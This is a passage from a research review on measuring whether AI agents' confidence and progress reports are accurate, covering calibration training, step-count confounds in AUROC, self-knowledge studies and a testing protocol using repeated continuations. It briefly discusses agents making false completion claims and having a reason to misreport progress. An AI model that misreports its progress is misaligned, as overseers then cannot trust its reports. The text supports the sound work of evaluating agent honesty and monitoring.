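Here c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. If the true chance is 20%, an agent earns 0.84 on average by stating 20% and 0.48 by stating 80%. An agent that can't tell its successes from its failures does best by always stating its overall success rate.

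An agent's confidence at a step can separate successful attempts from failed ones because it reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or where the step falls in the run. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so late steps mostly come from failures. Over all steps, a predictor that ranked steps only by position, with earlier steps higher, had an AUROC of 0.82, better than the untrained agent's 0.74. In the first three steps, the same predictor did no better than chance, so the AUROCs below use only those steps. The table shows the results for four variants of the training.

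| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19–20% |
| Average stated confidence, all steps | 48% | 8–16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, all tasks pooled | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| AUROC within tasks | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Most of the gain in calibration could come from learning the base rate of success. About 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and always forecasting that rate would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.05, within the trained agents' range of 0.044 to 0.054.

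The rise in pooled AUROC is real but modest, and it seems to come from recognizing hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent, set to always choose its most likely output, reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task. After training, first-step confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones. Training did not detectably improve the comparison within tasks, but that comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks per variant, so a small improvement remains possible.

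An experiment on recorded runs produced larger gains. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (a text adventure game) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (a simulated online store). But using only the step number and output length gave AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. The untrained agent also often failed to give a readable number, so part of the gain may come from better formatting.

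Hathidara describes live training in TextWorld as transfer, but the agent was retrained there. The result shows that the method can be repeated, but it doesn't show that confidence learned in one setting carries over to another. AUROC within tasks rose significantly over the first three steps, but the trained agent reached only 0.51, compared with 0.52 for a control agent rewarded only for using the right format. A larger Qwen model trained in ALFWorld gained 0.03 in pooled AUROC, which is within the margin of error.

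Recognizing hard tasks is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate working through tasks on a fixed budget. When the software chose tasks using another model's success rates and each task's typical cost, it solved 162, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not help. In simulations with artificial monitors, stopping runs early helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

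### Training models to recognize what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to say whether they could answer trivia questions. The model answers each question in one conversation and is asked in a separate one whether it knows the answer, "yes" or "no", so it can't judge an answer it has just written. The training method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores them, and shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matches whether it answered correctly, so it gains nothing by giving wrong answers on purpose.

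A model that gets nearly everything right can seem to know itself well by always saying "yes". Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched its results on 90.7% of questions, but always saying "yes" would have matched on 92.7%. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure that corrects for a general tendency to say "yes":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of "yes" replies on questions the model answers correctly, F is the share on questions it gets wrong, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Before training, the smallest Qwen model said "yes" on about 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, so d′ was 0.20. After training, the shares were 58% and 23%, and d′ was 0.93. The other four models also had d′ values between 0.89 and 1.02 after training, similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without this training.

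This is clear evidence of better discrimination, and learning a base rate can't explain it. But the models may have learned which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, without checking whether they know a particular answer. That could also explain why some of the skill carried over to a new format, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering, since a model could recognize an obscure subject in either format.

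To rule out familiarity, Park and colleagues taught the smallest model invented facts before training its self-judgments on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on questions about the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the self-judgments draw on the model's own knowledge. The test's other figures make that doubtful. The model got 48.9% of the questions wrong, so always replying "no" would have matched its results 48.9% of the time, and its actual replies matched 49.0%. If every reply was "yes" or "no", a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model almost always replied "no", so the score depends on a few "yes" replies.

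A better test would train a second model on the first one's record of right and wrong answers, then compare how well each predicts whether the first will answer new questions correctly. If the second model did equally well, the test would not show that the first benefits from access to its own knowledge. Park and colleagues also caution that knowing whether one can recall a fact differs from judging whether one can complete a chain of reasoning or a task with tools.

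## How to use the human findings to design and interpret tests of agents

The human experiments suggest what errors an agent might make in its reports and how to test for them. They cannot show that agents make the same errors, because people and language models may produce similar reports in different ways.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The best reason to compare people and agents is that both may infer their progress from cues instead of detecting it directly. Steyvers and Peters describe a possible parallel. In one of Koriat's theories, people feel confident when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, and researchers can estimate a model's confidence by checking whether its repeated answers agree. But the researchers make that check from outside, so it doesn't show that the model relies on such agreement when it states its confidence.

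People and models also seem to behave similarly in some respects. Steyvers and Peters cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models worked on the same tasks. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence ratings could be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues, also citing work by Cash and colleagues, note that models struggled to adjust their confidence based on their past performance, a limitation that people did not show.

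An agent can often reread the full text of its actions and their results, whereas the students in the 1987 study had only their memory of their attempts. The agent can report its progress well by summarizing that text, without any special access to its internal states. The record also allows experiments that are impossible with people. Researchers can copy an agent partway through a task, then ask each copy a different question, edit what one copy has read, or let all the copies continue and count how many succeed.

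Training shapes an agent's reports too. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models seldom express uncertainty partly because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer answers without it. A model could learn to sound more confident without getting better or worse at detecting its errors. The question format also affects the reports. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, more than 75% of models' ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values, and a 0–20 scale produced more informative ratings. A test result therefore applies only to the model version and question format tested.

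Finally, people report a feeling when they give a warmth rating, but agents don't need to have feelings to be tested. Liu and colleagues note that metacognition doesn't necessarily require consciousness. The tests below compare an agent's reports with what happens.

### Predictions that a test could refute

| Finding in people | Design rule for agents | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
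| Warmth rises on algebra but hardly at all before an insight | Include incremental and insight-like tasks | Reports of closeness rise earlier on incremental tasks | They rise equally early on both |
| Warmth can rise before a wrong answer | Keep the failed runs | Reports rise at least as steeply before false completion claims as before true ones | They rise reliably less before false claims |
| Other people's results predict success better than a person's own forecast | Collect other agents' success rates on the same tasks | The agent's own forecast adds nothing to those rates | Adding it improves predictions of new attempts |
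| Familiar questions seem answerable, and wrong details strengthen the feeling of knowing | Change the text of the record but not the state of the task | More text on the topic raises reported progress | Reports stay the same |
| Answers that are easy to process seem truer | Reword the same results more smoothly | Smoother wording raises success forecasts | Forecasts stay the same |
| People accept less certain answers after long effort | Ask for a forecast with each completion claim | Later claims come with lower forecasts | Forecasts don't fall with the length of the attempt |

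An incremental task for an agent might be to convert 40 files to a new format, with a separate check for each file. An insight-like task might be to decode a letter that stays unreadable until the agent realizes its numbers refer to the pages of a book. But a task that looks like an insight problem to the researcher may be routine for a model that has seen many such codes. Researchers can avoid the circularity in Metcalfe and Wiebe's definition of an insight problem if they classify tasks by how the chance of success changes during an attempt, rather than by the agent's reports.

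The comparison of right and wrong endings should include only runs in which the agent claimed completion. In the human studies, people gave wrong answers because they believed them, so a run that hits its action limit has no counterpart there. The agent should also log each candidate answer as soon as it appears. If reported progress rises mainly after the agent has found the answer it later submits, the rise may reflect growing willingness to accept that answer, as Hedne and colleagues suggested for people.

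Testing the last prediction requires comparing attempts at the same task, because long attempts mostly come from hard tasks. An agent might submit less certain answers on hard tasks even if its standard stayed fixed.

### Does the agent know more than an outsider?

To test the third prediction, researchers can fit one forecast using other agents' success rates alone and another using those rates plus the agent's own forecast, then compare their Brier scores on new attempts. An improvement doesn't show that the agent has private knowledge, because the agent may have read a record that the success rates leave out and that another model could also have read.

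*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) used a design that separates these possibilities. It compared a model's judgment of how random its own text generation had been with judgments from other models and from the same model acting as an outside reader. All of them saw the same prompt and generated sentence.

A fresh copy of a model that receives the whole conversation in its original form performs the same computation as the working agent, so their forecasts can differ only if the copy lacks something, such as hidden reasoning, or if researchers present the record differently, for example as someone else's work. A difference is therefore evidence about the missing text or the framing. Comparing different models is more informative about self-knowledge, but a stronger model may forecast better simply because it is stronger, so each model should forecast both its own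 runs and those of every other model.

Existing results on such questions conflict:

- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested models in this crossed way and found no consistent advantage for a model that predicts the correctness of its own answers.
- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behavior from a record of how they had behaved before. Their predictions had an average correlation of .19 with their actual behavior, while those of an outside model with the same record reached .28.
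- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. A model's explanations of its own behavior helped others predict that behavior better than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Access to private reasoning may account for part of this advantage, but models without such reasoning had it too.

The result on correctness comes closest to a success forecast, and it favors the prediction in the table. But none of the three studies tested reports of progress on long tasks, so the question remains open for agents.

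### Changing the record while the task stays the same

The cue-based view from the section on feeling of knowing predicts that an agent's reports depend on the amount of relevant text in its record. To test this, researchers can stop a run at one point and give copies of the agent different versions of the record:

- the original record
- the record with several pages of accurate but unneeded notes about the files involved
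- the record with an equal amount of unrelated text
- the record with one false note, such as "the login problem is solved"
- the record with the same results in smoother wording

The files and the rest of the environment are identical in all five cases, so the right answer to "which requirements are met now?" is too. Any difference between the average reports beyond the variation between repeated answers therefore comes from the text. The version with unrelated text is necessary because length alone may affect the reports. In Fu and colleagues' trivia tests, unrelated words lowered the model's score, and related words raised it.

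Success forecasts are harder to interpret. An agent that reads the false note "the login problem is solved" may stop working on it, which lowers its actual chance of success. Researchers therefore have to let copies of the agent finish the task with each version of the record, and compare each forecast with the success rate for that version. If the false note raises the forecast while success falls, the agent has been misled. If unneeded notes raise both the forecast and the success rate, the agent may have found them useful.

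Changes to the situation can have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool and assigned the next step to another system, they also changed what the agent still had to do. A change to the wording alone would be easier to interpret.

Familiarity can come from training as well as from the record, so some tasks should use software or facts invented for the test, as Park and colleagues did with trivia questions.

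### Why milestones fail when the solution comes suddenly

Tests of agents usually use milestones to measure actual partial progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks that take an average of 89 minutes per run, divides each task into fixed subtasks and has a program check each one. This works for a job such as converting 40 files. If 30 files pass, an agent that reports 75% progress is right.

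Milestones don't measure the chance of success, though. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the credit for subtasks often rose steadily in runs that never passed, and only 192 of 1,145 scored runs passed. An agent in a failed run could report steady progress, be right about every subtask, and still give no warning of failure.

Sudden solutions cause the opposite problem. The invented example below follows one attempt to decode the letter. A program checks three milestones: a working decoder, a decoded first page and the full text. From each point, 16 copies of the agent continue the task. The last two columns show how many copies succeed and how many more actions the successful ones typically need.

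| Actions so far | What the agent has just done | Milestones met | Copies that succeed | Typical further actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Counted how often each number occurs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 16 | 50 |
| 40 | Tried to match numbers to letters | 0 of 3 | 2 of 16 | 30 |
| 41 | Noticed that the numbers look like page references | 0 of 3 | 14 of 16 | 12 |
| 55 | Decoded the letter | 3 of 3 | finished | 0 |

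The agent has its decisive idea at action 41, when no file changes and no milestone is met. Judged by milestones, an agent that reports 0% progress until the end is perfectly accurate, and so is a program that always prints 0%. Milestones therefore can't show whether an agent recognizes the importance of its idea.

Continuing the task with copies of the agent from the same point can show whether its forecasts were accurate. If about 15% of copies succeed from action 40 and about 90% succeed from action 41, after the agent has the key idea, forecasts of 15% and 90% would both be close to the truth. The flat, low forecasts before the idea would not be a failure to sense the coming solution, since most copies never found it.

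The number of actions an agent still has to take is different from its chance of success. Suppose 15 of 16 copies of an agent started from the beginning of a task succeed, because nearly all of them eventually have the idea needed to solve it. The agent should then forecast success with high confidence from the start, even though it has completed nothing and is still far from the solution.

### Measuring the truth by repeated continuation

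Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the correct success forecast at a given point as the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far:

q = P(success | history up to this point)

In practice, q is the share of successes among many continuations from the same point. This is a fairer standard than the outcome of one run, because an agent's forecast of 70% may have been exactly right even if the run fails.

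Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this probability for failed coding runs. They rebuilt the task's state at chosen points by repeating the agent's recorded commands in a fresh environment, and dropped a run if any output differed from the original. They then gave the agent the recorded messages and let it continue with the number of actions it had left, 8 to 32 times per point. A continuation counted as a success if it passed the task's own tests.

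Of 47 failed runs, 30 lost their chance of success gradually and 17 lost it abruptly, with at least half of the loss in a single drop. The largest drop usually came while the agent was still reading code. In 35 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, so a milestone based on the code could not have detected it in time. In one run, a search at the sixth step led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting library. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

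Shen and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results concern sudden drops in the success rate rather than sudden solutions. Their main analysis also fitted a curve that could never rise. That is reasonable for most failures, but it would hide the sudden rise that researchers look for when they study insight. A study of insight should use the unsmoothed success rates and include successful runs.

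Having another language model read the record is a poor substitute for continuations. Shen and colleagues asked four models to mark the first mistake in each run. In 107 of the 162 cases where a model marked a step, the measured chance of success did not fall at that step. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

The main drawback of continuations is that a test can need so many of them. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 per run, partly because they were trying to find the exact step where the run went wrong. A test of progress reports can use a few fixed checkpoints instead. Four checkpoints with 16 continuations each require 64. *RESCUE* (2026), which applies the method to robots, reduces the number further by starting with four continuations and adding more only where the result is close to the decision threshold.

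A success rate measured from a small number of continuations is very uncertain. If all K continuations fail, the highest true success rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level solves (1 − p)^K = 0.05. According to *REIN* (2026), this limit is 31% for 8 continuations, 17% for 16, 9% for 32 and 5% for 64. The uncertainty is largest when the true rate is near 50%. At 50%, the rate measured from 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so even a perfect forecast will often seem off by 10 points or more.

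The method also requires a task that researchers can restore exactly. Shen and colleagues could rebuild about three quarters of the runs they tried, and the others produced output that varied each time. The method would rarely work for an agent that sends real emails or talks to real customers.

### A protocol for testing progress reports

1. Start with many tasks. Run the agent several times on each without asking for reports, and keep the tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Shen and colleagues required two to six successes in eight attempts, which left 21 of 150 tasks.
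2. Fix the checkpoints in advance by the number of actions, for example after 5, 10, 20 and 40. Save the environment and the conversation at each one.
3. At each checkpoint, make a separate copy of the agent for each question. Ask the copy that one question, then discard it. The original run continues without having seen the question or the answer.
4. Determine the truth before reading the reports. Use milestones for current progress, and continuations for success forecasts and for the number of actions left.
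5. Carry out two further sets of new runs on the same tasks. In one, the agent reports within its own conversation, as it would in ordinary use. In the other, it never reports.
6. For every report that was due, record whether the agent gave one, whether it was readable and whether it was right.
7. Compare reports from the same task and the same checkpoint, then average over tasks. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, since reports from one run share an outcome.

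The questions could be worded as follows:

- "Which of these requirements are met now?"
- "You have 60 actions left. How likely is it that the finished work will pass its tests?"
- "How many more actions will you need?"

The forecast has to state the action limit because the correct answer depends on it. In Shen and colleagues' study, 31% of the continuations failed by running out of actions. When the researchers restored the full limit for ten of the runs, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of them.

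Comparing runs with and without reports shows whether reporting changes the work. Wang and colleagues tested a reporting duty, but they also changed the length of the instructions and the rule for ending the session. In this test, the reporting request should be the only difference, and a report should never end the run. An agent that can't end the run by reporting has one less reason to misreport, though it still might. The runs used to select the tasks can't serve as controls, because the selection makes their success rates unrepresentative.

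Comparing reports from discarded copies with reports from within the conversation would also show whether an agent's earlier reports raise its later ones. This effect may be one reason the two coding studies found opposite trends.

### Missing reports and unfinished runs

Researchers sometimes replace a missing report with a neutral value, which makes an agent that doesn't answer look like one that doesn't know. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* counts a missing or unreadable confidence rating as 50%. In one of its tests in a simulated online store, the untrained agent gave a readable rating only 8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.502. AUROC compares the ratings for successes with the ratings for failures. If ratings were missing equally often for both, about 85% of these comparisons (0.92 × 0.92) were ties between two filled-in values. The AUROC therefore shows very little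 about the ratings the agent gave.

A better summary gives both the share of reports that were readable and the accuracy of those reports. It should also show whether reports were missing more often in failed runs. If they were, the remaining reports overrepresent successful runs, and missing reports may help to predict failure.

Runs that reach the action limit also need a rule. If the question was whether the agent would succeed within the limit, such a run is a failure. If the question was whether it would ever succeed, the outcome is unknown, and counting it as a failure rewards low forecasts. Raghu and colleagues weight the two possible outcomes by the chance of success at the point where the run stopped. For example, if the agent forecast 60% and 25% of the continuations from that point succeed, the expected squared error is 0.25 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.31, compared with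 0.36 if the run counts as a failure. This method assumes that the limit was fixed in advance, and it can give the wrong answer if a monitor stopped the run because it was going badly.

Success forecasts also allow a check that needs no continuations. Accurate forecasts can rise or fall within a run, as Raghu and colleagues emphasize, but their average over all runs should equal the overall success rate at every checkpoint. Runs that have ended must stay in the average, as 100% if they succeeded and 0% if they failed. If 40% of all attempts succeed, and half of all attempts have a 70% chance of success midway, the other half must have a 10% chance on average. An agent whose average forecast climbs from 40% to 60% is becoming overconfident. Average progress should normally rise as the agents get work done, which is another reason to ask about progress and success separately.

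### How the number of steps can look like foresight

In this invented example, successful runs last two checkpoints and failed runs last four. The agent gives the same forecasts in the same order in every run, so they contain no information about how a particular run is going.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 80% | 70% | ended | ended |
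| Failed runs | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

For each pair of one successful and one failed run, a pooled AUROC makes 2 × 4 = 8 comparisons:

- The success's 80% is higher than 70%, 60% and 50%, and ties with 80%.
- The success's 70% is higher than 60% and 50%, ties with 70%, and is lower than 80%.

The successful run's report is higher in five of the eight comparisons, tied in two and lower in one. The pooled AUROC is (5 + 2/2) / 8 = 0.75, which looks like moderate skill. But the AUROC is only 0.5 at checkpoint 1, where every run reports 80%, and at checkpoint 2, where every run reports 70%. At the last two checkpoints, no successful runs are left to compare.

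If the agent had reported 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% in that order in the same runs, the pooled AUROC would have been 0.25. The agent would have looked worse than guessing only because its confidence rose as it worked.

Placing checkpoints at fixed fractions of a run makes the problem worse. Halfway through, a successful run in the table is at its first checkpoint, where the forecast is 80%, while a failed run is at its second, where the forecast is 70%. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, although the forecasts are still uninformative. You also can't ask a working agent for a report at the halfway point, because nobody knows yet when the run will end. Kaddour and colleagues used fixed fractions, but their AUROCs during the runs were still low.

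Averaging a score over each run's length has a similar effect. Raghu and colleagues prove that their trajectory score rewards accurate forecasts when the weight of each step is fixed in advance, but in their experiments the weights depend on how long each run turned out to be. With equal weights within each run, a report in this example counts for one half in a successful run and one quarter in a failed one. If the true chance of success at checkpoint 1 is 40%, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 57%, so the score would reward overconfidence. Giving each checkpoint the same weight in every run avoids this.

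The confound is large in real data. The confidence of Hathidara's untrained agent had a pooled AUROC of 0.740, but the step number alone predicted success better. When Hathidara compared only reports from the same task and step, the AUROC fell to 0.633 (95% interval 0.565 to 0.715). About half of the apparent advantage over guessing remained, and this part is better evidence that the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

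The number of steps still helps predict failure, since long runs often fail. But software can count steps without asking the agent, so tests should judge the agent's reports by how much they improve on predictions made from the step count alone.

### What each result would permit

The table assumes that the researchers followed the protocol and that the pattern is too large to be due to chance.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
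|---|---|
| Forecasts stay low before a sudden success, and few continuations succeed until then | The forecasts were accurate. The flat line is not a sign of poor monitoring. |
| Forecasts stay low after most continuations have begun to succeed | The agent's reports missed a real improvement. |
| Reported progress stays at zero, but most continuations succeed throughout | The progress reports may be right. Only low success forecasts would be wrong. |
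| Reports rise equally before true and false completion claims | The rise is no reason to trust the answer. It may follow time spent or willingness to stop. |
| Pooled AUROC is high, but AUROC within tasks and checkpoints is 0.5 | The agent may recognize easy tasks, or its reports may follow the step number. Nothing shows that it can tell a good attempt from a bad one. |
| AUROC within tasks and checkpoints is high, but forecasts are too high | The agent can tell better attempts from worse ones. Past outcomes can correct the scale. |
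| Reported progress changes with the wording of the record while the task stays the same | The reports depend partly on text that is irrelevant to progress. This doesn't show that people and agents use cues in the same way. |
| Reported progress does not change with the wording | The tested wording has little influence. Other cues may still matter, and direct access to progress remains unproven. |
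| An outside model forecasts equally well from the same record | The record is enough to explain the agent's accuracy. |
| Each model forecasts its own runs better than other models do, after allowing for their general skill | The agent's reports use information about itself that outsiders lack. |
| Reports are missing, but a direct question gets the right answer | The agent failed to report. Its monitoring may be sound. |
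| A report is wrong, but the agent's reasoning at the time states the truth | The error arose in the reporting. It is not evidence of poor monitoring. |
| Agents that report succeed less often than agents that don't | Reporting changes the work, so the reports may not describe how the agent performs without them. |
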